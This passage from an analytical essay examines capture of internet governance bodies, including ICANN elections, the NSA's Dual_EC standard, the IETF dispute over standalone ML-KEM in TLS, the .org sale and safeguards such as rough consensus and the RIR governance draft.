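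"Unverifiable" was a fair description, but the board could have tried several remedies before abolition. The Carter Center's observer suggested hiring a contractor to manage the voter roll, and the NGO and Academic ICANN Study recommended a strongly worded code of conduct for campaigns. Restricting the electorate was more difficult. If only owners of domain names could vote, companies would dominate, since by one estimate they held more than 80% of the names in generic domains such as .com, and a well-funded campaign could register more names. A membership fee would deter casual applicants but would also favour wealthy countries and companies. These objections to two filters are valid, but they do not show that every filter would fail.

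### Or was it the insiders?

Critics thought the people already running ICANN had used the fear of capture to get rid of voters they did not want. Danny Younger, who worked in customer service for a domain name company, answered Lynn the next day. Younger (2002), in *ICANN*, argued that management had always meant to deny users their seats. The Center for Effective Government reported the complaint that ICANN was removing the democratic element on which it was founded to give governments a larger role.

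The critics had some evidence. An early draft of the rules would have required outside candidates to win endorsements from 10% of their region's electorate, although ICANN would not give them members' email addresses. ICANN's nominating committee filled five of the seven places on the European ballot. After the election, ICANN gave its 76,000 members no forum and nothing to do, and the membership then declined. The way the board ended the elections also supported the critics' case. Auerbach (2002), in *Diary*, wrote that the public never saw the Accra resolutions beforehand and that most reached directors only a few hours before the meeting. He was a difficult colleague and hostile to the board, but he was a director, and by July he had won a lawsuit over access to ICANN's books, according to openDemocracy (2002).

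However, ICANN's board gave way to its critics more than once. It restored direct elections at its Cairo meeting, accepted a 2% threshold instead of 10%, and extended the terms of the remaining user directors after protests in Yokohama. Two outsiders won seats under its rules. A board determined from the beginning to exclude users probably would not have made these concessions.

The test for capture applies to incumbents as well as newcomers. Here the incumbents' own actions clearly shifted policy, cutting users from half the planned seats to one, but their intent is not established. The decision would have suited both directors who honestly feared fraud and directors who disliked being challenged, and both kinds may have voted for it. A double standard is easier to establish. According to the study, only a handful of businesses took part in choosing the directors who represented business,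 yet few people at ICANN considered those directors illegitimate. The board acted only against newcomers, although a small electorate of regulars is also easy to capture.

### APNIC in 2023

APNIC's voters are organisations that have a contract with it and pay fees, and the number of votes each one has depends on its address holdings. Its elections therefore do not have ICANN's problem of unknown voters, and registering thousands of new individuals would achieve nothing. Anyone who wants to win has to persuade existing members or get control of their votes.

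In 2023 several candidates for APNIC's board, its Executive Council, had links to a single address-leasing business, and members complained about how campaigners had canvassed them. None of the linked candidates won a seat. The rules at the time allowed them to stand, and canvassing is a normal part of elections, so their candidacies alone were not misconduct. But a registry decides who may hold addresses and on what terms. A leasing business has an unusually direct interest in those decisions, so several seats for people linked to one would have been a problem even if every vote had been honest.

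APNIC afterwards changed its bylaws to tighten the rules on who may stand for election, but it kept the vote. This was a much smaller step than ICANN's. It was also easier, because APNIC already knew who its voters were, while ICANN would have had to build a reliable electoral roll of individuals in more than 190 countries.

The new rules did not cause the 2023 result, because members rejected the linked candidates before the rules existed. Limits on candidates do not prevent misleading canvassing or stop a business from backing somebody who has no formal tie to it. They also give whoever decides which candidates are eligible some control over the outcome, as ICANN's nominating committee had when it filled most of the European ballot. But APNIC's members can still vote out a board that abuses its rules, a power ICANN's users lost in 2002.

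## How have employers, states and investors gained influence without elections?

The IETF has no electorate to recruit, so anyone who wants to shape its standards has to do it another way. Companies mostly pay people to work on them. Governments do the same, and their decisions about what to buy and certify also affect everyone who sells to them. In 2019 an investment firm took a more direct approach and offered to buy the organisation that runs .org.

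### Who writes IETF standards

Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, a working document that has no official standing until a group adopts it. Successful drafts become RFCs, the numbered series in which the IETF publishes its standards and some informational documents. RFCs list their authors and usually their employers. A few big equipment makers still write many RFCs, but these companies no longer come mainly from one country. According to running counts by Jari Arkko, a former IETF chair, Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, has employed more RFC authors than any other company. Huawei, its Chinese competitor, hardly appeared before the mid-2000s but then became one of the largest contributors. North America's share of authors has fallen, while Europe's and Asia's have risen.

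Most drafts never become RFCs, and these counts leave out the failures. Marcelo Santos, a computer scientist in Brazil, is studying where drafts stall by using the IETF's database to reconstruct each one's history, authors, employers and region. *Research and Analysis of Standard-Setting Processes Research Group*, a July 2026 meeting agenda from the IRTF, the IETF's research arm, summarises his early results. A draft's fate seems to depend largely on whether a working group adopts it. Some patterns that looked clear in simple comparisons, such as differences between regions, seem to change once he accounts for adoption. Santos calls these observations preliminary and is still refining the analysis.

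If the finding holds up, a company seeking influence would do best to act early. An adoption call may last two weeks and draw few replies, whereas a draft has usually had months of attention by last call. The adoption call that began the dispute over web encryption described below drew 30 participants, so a firm with five engineers on the list could have made up a sixth of them without doing anything improper.

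As with the ten engineers, concentration would not prove capture even if the author counts were perfect, because they cannot show what a group would have decided without those authors. Colin Perkins of the University of Glasgow, who chaired the IRTF until 2025, is drafting guidance on interpreting this kind of data.

The counts can also miss influence entirely. *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026), the draft at the centre of the encryption dispute, lists only Connolly as author, with Selkie Cryptography as her affiliation. A table of authors by employer would credit the draft to that firm and record no government involvement, although the draft's fiercest critics see it as something the US National Security Agency (NSA) wanted.

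### The NSA's random number generator

That suspicion goes back to Dual_EC. Encryption software needs random numbers that attackers cannot predict, and it usually makes them by stretching a short secret seed. Dual_EC was a method for doing this. The NSA designed it, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian cryptography standards, published it in 2006. The method uses two fixed public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and repeats three steps:

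1. The generator starts with a secret number *s*.
2. It multiplies Q by *s* and outputs one coordinate of the result, minus 16 bits.
3. It multiplies P by *s*, and a coordinate of that result becomes the next secret number.

Suppose somebody knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. They take one output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits to recover the point *s*Q. Multiplying that by *d* gives *s*P, which contains the next secret. They use a little more output to check which guess was right, and from then on they can predict everything the generator produces. Nobody can feasibly work out *d* from P and Q alone, but whoever chose the points could have started with *d*.

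Two Microsoft researchers pointed this out publicly in 2007, but NIST kept the standard. In 2013, newspapers citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden reported that the NSA had pushed the design through and become the standard's sole editor. NIST then told people to stop using the standard and withdrew it. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its software. The NSA's director of research later called the agency's failure to drop its support regrettable, but did not admit to a back door. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, counts back doors in standards among the NSA activities that Snowden exposed.

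Of these cases, Dual_EC comes closest to meeting the test for capture. The public interest was easy to state, since a random number generator should be unpredictable to everyone. The design went against that interest, and the NSA's own actions explain why NIST adopted it. Proof of intent depends on leaked documents, which outsiders almost never see. But NIST is a government agency that had good reason to rely on the NSA's mathematicians, and the NSA needed to persuade very few people.

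The NSA had less success at the IETF. In the late 2000s an NSA employee co-wrote an Internet-Draft that would have made TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, reveal more random output during each connection. Researchers later showed that the change would have made attacks on Dual_EC much faster. The IETF never adopted the draft.

### Post-quantum encryption without a backup

When a browser connects to a website, TLS lets the two sides agree on a secret key. They have usually used elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break. An adversary can record traffic now and decrypt it once such a machine exists. ML-KEM, which NIST standardised in August 2024, is based on lattices, a different kind of mathematics that should resist quantum computers. But cryptographers have studied it for less time, and someone may yet find a flaw.

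A hybrid key exchange runs both ML-KEM and an elliptic-curve method and mixes the results, so an attacker has to break both. With the most widely used version of ML-KEM, the elliptic-curve part adds 32 bytes to a 1,184-byte message. Connolly's draft specifies ML-KEM alone, and people disagree about whether the IETF should publish that option.

Two of the TLS working group's chairs, Joseph Salowey and Sean Turner, asked on 1 April 2025 whether the group should adopt the draft. Connolly, the third chair, recused herself because she wrote it. Two weeks and about 40 messages later, Salowey and Turner announced that the adoption call had passed. Daniel J. Bernstein, the cryptographer who designed the elliptic curve in the main hybrid, objected the same day. In June he complained to the area directors that the chairs had got both the procedure and the conclusion wrong (Bernstein, 2025, *Complaint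 regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft*). He goes further on his blog, which is indexed in cr.yp.to's *NSA and IETF, part 9* (2026). In one post he asks whether an attacker can "simply purchase standardization of weakened cryptography", and in another he accuses the IETF of censoring dissent.

Bernstein appealed in August to the IESG, the steering group of area directors that approves IETF documents. The IESG's *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025) denied the appeal without ruling on the adoption and told him to refile it in the proper form. When he appealed again in October, the IESG (2025) refused to reopen the procedural points but accepted that it still had to be decided whether the TLS group had reached rough consensus to adopt. It gave that question to Paul Wouters, the area director responsible for the group.

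Wouters was an awkward choice because he had already answered Bernstein's complaints in April and June, and had said that he alone would handle them because the security directors divide up the working groups. Bernstein's April 2026 complaint (cr.yp.to, 2026) also quotes a public remark from October 2025 in which Wouters suggested, evidently not in earnest, that perhaps the chairs, the steering group and everyone else were corrupt and only Bernstein was right. Bernstein replied that this overstated the support for adoption and understated the opposition. He is right at least that he was not alone, since Wouters's own review lists six opponents.

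That review, which Wouters sent to the IETF (2025) mailing list in November, counted 23 people for adoption, 6 against and 1 ambivalent. It sets out the arguments fairly fully:

- Supporters wanted a document for organisations that rely on NIST's standards and certification, in the US and abroad. They also said that one method is simpler than two.
- Opponents said that a failsafe is better than none, that it costs almost nothing, and that outsiders would take an RFC for an endorsement.
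- Wouters answered that identifiers for standalone ML-KEM already existed, that products already used them, and that only an adopted document would let the group publish warnings about it.

His last point is good, but he was less convincing when he called it odd to urge a quick move to post-quantum methods while worrying that they might have flaws. Someone with both worries would choose a hybrid. In his reply (cr.yp.to, 2025), Bernstein accused Wouters of denying him due process, arguing that nobody could tell from the review what its terms meant or what procedure Wouters was applying.

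### Three last calls

Publishing the draft was harder than adopting it. In December 2025, after the first last call, Salowey (2025) told the group in *WG Last Call* that it had no consensus to publish the draft as it stood. The largest number of participants wanted to publish it unchanged, a significant number wanted changes, and a small but vocal number wanted no document at all. A second call ended the same way, according to the chairs' slides for the March 2026 IETF meeting.

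By the time the chairs tried again on 24 June, the group had made several changes in the critics' favour. Salowey (2026) explained in *WG Last Call* that it had agreed to mark the main hybrid as recommended in the public registry of TLS methods and to leave standalone ML-KEM unrecommended. It had also banned the reuse of keys across connections, another of the critics' complaints. Salowey also noted that the standards groups for Wi-Fi, mobile phones and radio networks had written in support of an RFC that they could refer to.

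The last call then attracted a campaign. In *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, sent to a cryptography mailing list on 2 July, Lee (2026) called the process a vote and urged readers to take part. He claimed that the second call had split 22 to 21, that an NSA employee had posted for the first time, and that the chairs were holding back Bernstein's messages for moderation. He later listed six supporters of the draft, five of them employees of the NSA, its British counterpart GCHQ or the US defence department. The list left out most supporters, as the 2025 adoption call alone had 23, including engineers from companies such as Ericsson.

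One participant replied in the same thread that moderators had restricted Bernstein because he repeatedly refused to follow the list's rules, and that chairs could ignore dozens of newcomers who turned up in July to object. Dukhovni (2026), another supporter of the draft, thought that recruiting "votes" from outsiders had damaged the process. This is Resnick's example of the hundred recruits, except that the recruiters here believed they were resisting a powerful agency.

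On 19 July Salowey declared rough consensus to publish. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that more people had supported publication than opposed it, and that Salowey said raw numbers could not settle the question. Salowey put support at "roughly 7/10" among existing participants and people with demonstrated expertise. Hours later, Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's team on post-quantum cryptography, asked how the chairs had reached that figure. Salowey replied that the emails were public, that no threshold defines rough consensus, and that the chairs would release no further analysis.

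Ivezic, a security consultant, thinks the group reached a defensible result but faults the counting, which seems right. The chairs had good reason to discount people who had joined the list to vote. But whoever decides who counts as an expert has a lot of control over the fraction, and the chairs should have explained the one they published. An explanation mattered more because some prominent cryptographers were still opposed, among them Tanja Lange, who said nobody had addressed her concerns, and Nadim Kobeissi, whose formal analysis of TLS the chairs had cited in support of a new call.

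The IESG's *Last Call* (2026) opened Connolly's draft to comments from the whole IETF on 30 July, with a deadline two weeks later. The draft has since gone to the RFC editor for publication. The IESG also approved *Post-quantum hybrid ECDHE-MLKEM Key Agreement for TLSv1.3* as a proposed standard, whereas Connolly's document will only be informational. The registry will list her three methods with an "N", which means that the IETF has taken no position on whether they are suitable. The chairs had her add that definition to the text, along with a warning about poor random number generators, for which she cites the research on attacking TLS through Dual_EC.

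### Did the NSA get its way?

The Internet Architecture Board, which hears appeals against the steering group, also denied the appeal Bernstein filed in April 2026. After people quoted its answer selectively, the board clarified to the TLS group that it had denied the appeal. No appeal body found that the NSA had bought or distorted the decision, but that alone is weak evidence that it hadn't, because the IETF was judging its own conduct.

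The better argument against capture concerns the result, because critics would have to show that the public is worse off with an optional, unrecommended method than without one. It could be, since if someone breaks ML-KEM, every recorded session that relied on it alone becomes readable at once, and many buyers will see "RFC" and never check the registry. But vendors had already shipped the method, and the IETF recommends the safer alternative in that registry. The NSA is also not the only plausible cause, since the Wi-Fi and mobile phone groups wanted the document for their own reasons.

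The NSA clearly had influence, and much more of it came from the agency's cryptographic rules for systems that hold classified US information than from the five intelligence employees on the mailing list. Those rules prescribe standalone ML-KEM, so suppliers need a way to implement it whatever the TLS group thinks, and some of their engineers ask the IETF for a specification. The wider argument from certification has weakened. Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026) reports that NIST has confirmed a way to certify hybrids, so a company that sells only to civilian agencies no longer has an obvious need to drop the backup algorithm.

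Events in December 2026 have complicated the argument about backups. On 2 December the NSA told owners of classified systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster, and US agencies said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. Soghoian collects clues about which cryptography is affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library and supported Connolly's draft, infers that the problem may be an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Nobody has confirmed this. If he is right, the elliptic-curve backup in a hybrid adds less protection than its defenders assumed, although a hybrid would still be at least as strong as ML-KEM alone. The news also shows how suddenly a trusted method can weaken, which was the reason for combining two.

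### New IP

China's best-known attempt to redesign the internet's basic protocols bypassed the IETF. In September 2019 Huawei, the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Unicom, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology took a proposal called New IP to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. They argued that today's protocols could not support future uses such as holographic calls, which need guaranteed delivery times, and that the ITU should design a successor from the top down.

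The Financial Times brought Huawei's New IP proposal to wide attention in March 2020. Critics in the article said the proposal would build state control into the network, for instance by making it easier to cut off a particular device. Huawei replied that the work was purely technical and open to engineers from anywhere. The IETF told the ITU that it had seen no evidence that existing protocols could not evolve to meet the stated needs, and several Western governments opposed the plan. The ITU did not adopt it as a work programme, though parts of it were proposed again under other names.

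Member states have the final say in the ITU, so it is not a multistakeholder body. Companies may join and contribute documents, but they cannot vote. New IP's sponsors were trying to move a decision from the IETF, where engineers would have demanded answers, to the ITU, where governments carry more weight. Huawei's many IETF authors could get individual drafts through working groups, but replacing the internet protocol would have needed agreement from competitors who saw no reason to replace it. Other governments stopped New IP, and the IETF could only supply them with arguments.

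### The sale of .org

The registry for a domain such as .org keeps the master list of its names and collects a yearly fee for each one. Public Interest Registry, a nonprofit that the Internet Society controls, has run .org since 2003. The Internet Society supports the IETF and campaigns for wider internet access. In November 2019 it announced it would sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, and later disclosed the price of $1.13 billion. ICANN had lifted the limit on .org prices only months before the announcement, despite thousands of objections.

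Many charities feared that an investor owning .org would raise fees or give in to demands to censor critical groups. Hundreds of nonprofits signed a petition, and protesters gathered outside ICANN's office in Los Angeles. The Internet Society answered that the proceeds of the sale would give it a secure endowment. The investor, Ethos, offered to limit price rises for eight years and to set up a council that could veto some changes. Marc Rotenberg, a former chair of the registry, still called the secrecy of the deal "a failure of process" (EPIC, *ICANN Delays .ORG Sale After California Attorney General Objects*, 2020).

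Unlike the protesters, ICANN could block the sale, because its contract with the registry gave it a say over any change of control. Its board repeatedly postponed the decision. In January 2020, ICANN announced that California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, including ICANN, had asked for information about the deal (ICANN, 2020).

Xavier Becerra, then California's attorney general, wrote to ICANN on 15 April 2020, the day before its board was due to decide whether to allow the transfer of the .org registry to Ethos Capital. Murphy (2020), in *As ICANN meets to decide .org's fate*, quotes the letter's opening, which urged ICANN to reject the transfer. Gizmodo reproduces the main argument, which was that ICANN had originally chosen Public Interest Registry for its commitment to non-commercial users, and that a firm that existed to profit from those users would lack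 the qualities for which the registry was chosen. The Register (2020) reported that the letter arrived hours before the meeting and that the board then postponed its decision for the fourth time, until 4 May. On 30 April the board refused its consent, objecting to the replacement of a nonprofit with an owner that answered to investors and to the $360 million of debt that the deal would have placed on the registry. Ethos said that ICANN had exceeded its authority.

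Becerra probably determined the board's decision. By April ICANN had heard the charities' arguments for five months without refusing the sale. It refused 15 days after Becerra, who had legal power over it, told it to. The timing alone doesn't prove that he caused the refusal, and the directors may have been moving toward one anyway, particularly as they kept asking Ethos for more information. But the attorney general could take them to court, while a petition could only embarrass them. IPS News' *ICANN delays .org sale again after scathing letter from California AG* explains that his job included making sure that ICANN kept the promise of public benefit in its founding articles.

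The protests helped, because they gave Becerra a controversy to look into, and Ethos made concessions on price only after the protesters complained. The protesters were also lucky that ICANN was incorporated in California. Becerra answered to Californian voters and had no duty to charities in Kenya or Brazil with .org addresses. A nonprofit based somewhere with a less active regulator could have approved the same sale.

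## Which rules against capture held, and why?

Internet bodies cannot count on a regulator like Becerra, so most also have their own rules that make capture harder. Some of these rules make extra supporters useless, while others only make them tedious to recruit. The second kind protects much less against anyone who can pay to have the recruiting done.

### Objections instead of votes

Under the IETF's rule of rough consensus, a hundred people lose in both of Resnick's examples, because the chair asks only whether the group has answered the objection. In the example of the engineer with a hundred recruits, about six experts in a small working group agree on a protocol that uses a well-known algorithm, but one of them has a more elegant algorithm that runs especially well on their own hardware. The others reply that many products already use the well-known one, that it works acceptably even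 on the objector's hardware, and that anything new carries a risk. That answers the objection on technical grounds, so the chair can declare rough consensus even though the objector is still unhappy. Resnick thinks the same principle applies if the recruits are competent developers, although the chair's decision is harder.

He also rejects trades in which two participants, each with a real objection to the other's proposal, agree to drop their objections. This looks like agreement, but both designs can go through with their problems unaddressed. A company with many drafts in progress has more to trade than a volunteer with one, and a chair may never learn about the deal.

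The rule is less settled than Resnick makes it sound. His document is informational and changes no procedure. The IETF's formal guidelines from the 1990s describe rough consensus as the "dominant view" of the group, and add that 51% does not qualify and that 99% is better than rough. Applying those percentages requires counting. A 2013 review of Resnick's draft objected that he was proposing fundamental changes to IETF practice while appearing to clarify it, and the published version concedes that his account departs from the older wording. Salowey's "roughly 7/10" in the 2026 dispute over web encryption suggests that chairs still count.

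Even so, the rule mostly worked in that dispute. The people who joined the list in July to vote did not decide the outcome, while critics who had given reasons in the earlier rounds got real changes to the text. The weak point was the chairs' discretion. Resnick admits that a finding of rough consensus relies heavily on the judgement of whoever makes it, and that an appeals body would find the case of the hundred recruits very hard to resolve. Someone who cannot win by numbers therefore has a reason to want a sympathetic chair.

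### Two seats out of ten

A nominating committee with ten voting members chooses the IETF's area directors, who appoint the chairs and hear appeals, which makes the committee an obvious target for capture. *IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process* (Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood, 2020) requires the ten to be drawn at random from volunteers. The organisers publish a numbered list of volunteers and announce in advance which public random numbers, such as lottery results, they will feed into a fixed formula. Anyone can then rerun the calculation and check that nobody chose the committee by hand.

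A random draw stops a firm from choosing which of its people serve, but the firm could still tell all of them to volunteer. The rules therefore allow no more than two committee members with the same primary affiliation. If the draw produces a third, the chair skips that person and takes the next name.

A firm that supplies a share *p* of a large pool would win 10*p* seats on average without the limit. With the limit, it would win 2 − 2(1 − *p*)¹⁰ − 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹ seats on average, which is the chance of winning at least one seat plus the chance of winning at least two.

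| Firm's share of volunteers | Average seats without the limit | Chance of six or more seats without the limit | Average seats with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | under 0.1% | 0.9 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 2% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 38% | 2.0 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 92% | 2.0 |

The two-seat limit has little effect on a firm with a tenth of the volunteers. A firm that goes from a quarter of the pool to three quarters gains only about a third of a seat on average. No firm can hold a majority on its own, because a majority takes six seats, which must be filled by people from at least three employers.

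The limit depends on accurate information about who employs whom. A firm could pay consultants who list their own small companies, and a government's agencies, contractors and universities all count as different affiliations. The limit also doesn't restrict a campaign whose supporters have no common employer, like the people who answered the call to "vote" on encryption.

The committee depends on its eligibility rules to protect it against that kind of campaign. Volunteers once had to have attended three of the last five IETF meetings in person. The IETF meets three times a year around the world, so this meant flights, hotels and several months of planning. The pandemic moved the meetings online, and in 2023 Martin Duke's update to the rules, RFC 9389, made online attendance count permanently. Logging in to one session of a meeting is enough. The update also admits people who have recently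 chaired a working group or served as its secretary, and people who have written at least two recent RFCs. These changes are fair to engineers who do the work and cannot travel, but they removed most of the expense and planning that made the attendance rule a barrier. The rule still imposes a delay, because volunteers must already have attended past meetings.

In *The Openness Alibi*, published in November 2026, Lu objects to this feature at the address registries, arguing that they claim to represent every network in a region but demand a history of attendance or membership from anyone who wants to lead. Despite his commercial interest, he is right that such a rule treats a newcomer with a grievance the same as one who is paid to act for someone else. The IETF's version is milder than the ones he describes, because a person can satisfy it within a year.

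Nobody appears to have tried to pack the nominating committee since the limit took effect. The limit may have deterred someone, or nobody may have cared enough to try.

### ICANN's separate groups

ICANN divides its participants into groups and gives each a fixed number of seats. Policy for generic domains such as .com goes through a council with two houses. Registries and registrars, the companies that run and sell domain names under ICANN's contracts, fill one house, which has seven votes. The other house has thirteen votes, with six for commercial interests, six for noncommercial users and one for an appointee of ICANN's nominating committee. Under ICANN's bylaws, a binding policy needs two thirds of each house, or three quarters of one and a majority of the other.

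If somebody signed up thousands of new noncommercial members, much as Japanese employers signed up voters in 2000, and won all six noncommercial seats, they would still be one vote short of a majority in their house. They could not veto a policy that everyone else wanted, because the other seven votes in that house are a majority and the registries and registrars could provide the required three-quarters vote in their own house.

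Each group in this arrangement is smaller than the whole and so easier to take over, as with ICANN's regional contests in 2000. A large company may also qualify for several groups through its affiliates, for example as a registry, an internet provider and a trademark owner.

The Empowered Community applies the same principle to the board. Until 2016 ICANN maintained the internet's central records of names and numbers under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, which could in principle have given the work to someone else. In March 2014 the department announced that it would give up this role, provided that no government-led body replaced it. ICANN's participants then had to design another check on the board, and they gave five groups the power to act together. Recalling the whole board requires four groups in favor and no more than one opposed. Approving a change to the most basic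 bylaws requires three in favor and no more than one opposed. One captured group therefore cannot dismiss the board or protect it from dismissal, but two captured groups can block any joint decision.

So far the groups have used this power mainly on routine matters. The amendments they approved in July 2026 concerned a committee that monitors the upkeep of domain records and the periodic reviews of that work. Before the groups decided, ICANN had to hold a community forum, either between 11 May and 9 June or at its next public meeting (NRO, 2026). The Empowered Community has apparently never rejected a budget or recalled a board, so nobody knows how well it would work in a dispute. Its powers also do not extend to individual contracts, so the charities opposed to the .org sale could not have used them to veto it.

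### Testing the rules on paper

Before the American contract ended, the working group that designed these powers ran more than thirty "stress tests". For each one it described a crisis and compared how well ICANN's existing and proposed rules would cope. Some of the crises involved capture. In one, a faction took over a group by packing its working parties and elections. In another, litigants used ICANN's own appeal procedures to paralyse it.

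Stress Test 18 caused the most argument. ICANN's committee of governments gave advice by consensus, which meant that no government formally objected. If the board wanted to reject the advice, it first had to try to negotiate a solution that both sides could accept. But the committee could have changed its own procedures to allow majority voting, and a bloc of governments could then have forced the board to negotiate over advice that many other governments opposed. The new bylaws require the board to negotiate only over advice to which no government formally objects. In return, the board now needs a 60% vote to reject such advice, up from a simple majority. Some governments resented the change because theirs was the only group whose internal voting rule the others had treated as a threat.

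A thought experiment is an easy way to find a gap in a rule before an opponent does, though it cannot prove that the rule will hold. Someone playing the attacker would probably have noticed that AFRINIC's limit on proxies did not cover powers of attorney. CircleID's *Continuity Is Not Legitimacy* proposes similar tests for internet institutions in general, on the grounds that a body can keep its services running while losing the legitimacy its authority depends on.

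### A rulebook for failing registries

When ICANN threatened AFRINIC with a formal review in 2025, it had few rules to rely on. The policy on recognising address registries, ICP-2, dates from 2001. It has ten criteria for new registries but no procedure for withdrawing recognition, according to Domain Brief's *Erstmals soll geregelt werden, wie ein RIR seine Anerkennung verliert*. A council with members from all five regions has been writing a replacement. APNIC's *ASO AC delivers Recommended Draft RIR Governance Document to NRO EC* (2026) reports that the council delivered its recommended draft in July 2026.

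The NRO's draft *Governance Document for the Recognition, Operation, and Derecognition of Regional Internet Registries* would require every registry to have rules that prevent any person, entity or group of affiliated entities from effectively controlling it. Members would have to elect most of the board. The registry could not depend financially on any government or private party, apart from the fees it collects neutrally from members and address holders.

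These terms depend on the definition of control. ICANN Business Constituency's *BC Comment on The Second Draft of the RIR Governance Document* (2025) objected that the definition would not adequately prevent indirect influence through affiliates or proxies. The objection seems too strong for proxies, because control includes the power to determine an entity's participation in a registry's governance "by contract, or otherwise", and a person who collects hundreds of powers of attorney has that power. Loose coalitions are harder to cover. If two hundred members take a campaigner's advice but cast their own votes, no one controls them in this sense, and it would be worrying if a registry could decide otherwise.

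Another commenter, quoted in NRO's *RIR Governance Document Consultation Summary Report*, asked about large address holders who can take a registry to court if they fail to capture it. The draft governance document does not stop such lawsuits. It requires each registry to offer members a fair way to enforce their rights, and courts must keep their power to order interim measures, such as the freeze on AFRINIC's accounts. Taking that power away would be worse, because a registry that mistreats its members should have to answer to a judge.

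The draft does reduce what someone could gain by paralyzing a registry. Each registry would regularly share its records with a designated emergency operator. If a registry could not do its job, ICANN and two thirds of the other registries could bring in the operator for up to 90 days at a time. Such an operator might have kept issuing African addresses while AFRINIC had no board.

### Who audits, and who can ask

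Every registry would be audited at least once every five years. The second draft had required an audit every three years, but NRO's *RIR Governance Document Version 3* (2026) explains that the drafters decided this would distract registries from their work. Between audits, a majority of the other registries could request a narrower "compliance review" of specific obligations, as could 15% of the registry's members or 1,000 of them, whichever is fewer. ICANN could start one itself.

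The drafters worried that someone would use these reviews to burden a registry. Members would have to identify the provisions at issue and show that at least one of them had tried the registry's own procedures first. ICANN would decide whether the matter was serious enough for a review. Nobody could reopen an issue within a year of its resolution, and each initiating party could start no more than two reviews of the same registry between audits.

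These precautions look necessary. AFRINIC has fewer than 2,400 members, so 360 signatures would be enough to request a review, and 600 would be enough to propose derecognition, which requires 25% of members or 2,000. In June 2025 one party claimed to vote for nearly half of the membership. If its powers of attorney had been genuine and broad enough, it could have started both procedures. The draft counts each legal entity once, however many votes it has, but does not require members to sign in person. The drafters could fix this in the implementing procedures by adopting AFRINIC's September rule, under which the registry contacted each member to confirm who spoke for it.

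A registry facing a proposal for derecognition would first get a rehabilitation plan and time to carry it out. Two thirds of the other registries, or three of the four, would then have to support derecognition, and ICANN would make the final decision. ICANN and the registries could not amend the rules while a proposal was pending.

### Does the draft hand ICANN too much power?

*ICANN CEO's latest power play* (BTW Media, 2025) accused Lindqvist of "steadily centralizing power" through the second draft. Lu's company LARUS owns the outlet, but the accusation still deserves an answer on its merits.

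That second draft gave ICANN more to do, including the right to propose derecognition and to start an audit on its own. NRO's *RIR Governance Document Version 2* (2025) explains that commenters feared the registries would protect one another or shut out competitors, and ICANN is not a registry. The drafters refused two requests that would have gone much further, one to let ICANN recognise a new registry over the others' objections and one to make registries sign contracts with ICANN like those that bind the operators of generic domains. ICANN still cannot derecognise a registry or bring in an emergency operator without the other registries' support, and an audit does not automatically trigger a penalty.

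ICANN therefore could not take over a registry by itself. Critics can still object that ICANN would decide which reviews go ahead, carry them out or hire someone to do so, help write the rehabilitation plan, judge whether the registry had complied, and make the final decision on derecognition. The second draft required an external, independent auditor. NRO's *RIR Governance Document*, which marks the changes from that draft, shows that the drafters removed this requirement, and ICANN may now perform the audits itself. Restoring the outside auditor would be a small change and would answer the strongest part of the criticism.

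On the other hand, ICANN's power to reject frivolous requests would keep someone with 360 signatures from harassing a registry. Somebody has to have that power, and the other registries would be no more neutral than ICANN, since they are in the same business as the registry in question and have the same critics.

Other participants' opinions are mostly favourable. Netnod, a Swedish operator of internet infrastructure, considers the anti-capture terms relevant and balanced. In its *At-Large Workspace*, ALAC, ICANN's committee for individual users, welcomed the second draft's emergency and audit provisions but wanted a guarantee that people from the region would be represented when a derecognised registry hands over its work.

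None of this is in force yet. The council published the recommended draft on 1 September 2026 and left the next steps to the registries' chief executives, according to NRO's *Recommended Draft RIR Governance Document, Rationale Report, and Next Steps*. As of a joint meeting with the board in March (ICANN, 2026), the drafters aimed to finish before the end of the year. ASO's *Draft Timeline Q4 2025* scheduled the approval process to start in November. Once the document takes effect, existing registries will have three years to meet any obligation that ICP-2 did not already contain, so the new duties will not fully bind AFRINIC until late 2029 at the earliest.

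### Help from outside

Courts and attorneys general succeeded where internal rules offered no further remedy, because they could compel people to act. Whether they can help depends on where a body is incorporated, as the .org sale showed. The draft rules for registries would require each to have its legal home in its own region. This is reasonable, but it makes a whole continent depend on the quality of one country's courts. Well-resourced actors can also use the courts, as happened with AFRINIC.

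Neither internal nor external rules do much about a company that does most of the work. The IETF's limit applies to its nominating committee, not to the people who write drafts, and no judge will order volunteers to write them.

Several of the internal rules worked only because meeting them took effort, including the PIN ICANN sent by post, the IETF's attendance rule and the question that Resnick's chair put to each recruit. The two-per-employer limit would work just as well if volunteering took no effort. So would ICANN's fixed seats and AFRINIC's rule of one confirmed voter per member, provided the body knows who its participants are.

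| Safeguard | Inside or outside | Route it blocks | Case that tested it | Result | Needs effort to be costly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough consensus | Inside | Votes | Web encryption, 2026 | Recruits did not decide the outcome, but the chairs never explained their figure | Partly |
| Duty to answer objections | Inside | Exhausting the opposition | Web encryption, 2025–26 | Critics won changes, though some still felt ignored | Yes |
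| Random draw and two-per-employer limit | Inside | Votes | None known | Untested | No |
| Attendance rule for the IETF committee | Inside | Votes | None known | Untested, and weaker since online attendance counts | Yes |
| Posted PIN | Inside | Votes | ICANN, 2000 | Deterred the casual, failed against organised recruitment | Yes |
| Voting by known, fee-paying members | Inside | Votes | APNIC, 2023 | Linked candidates lost | No |
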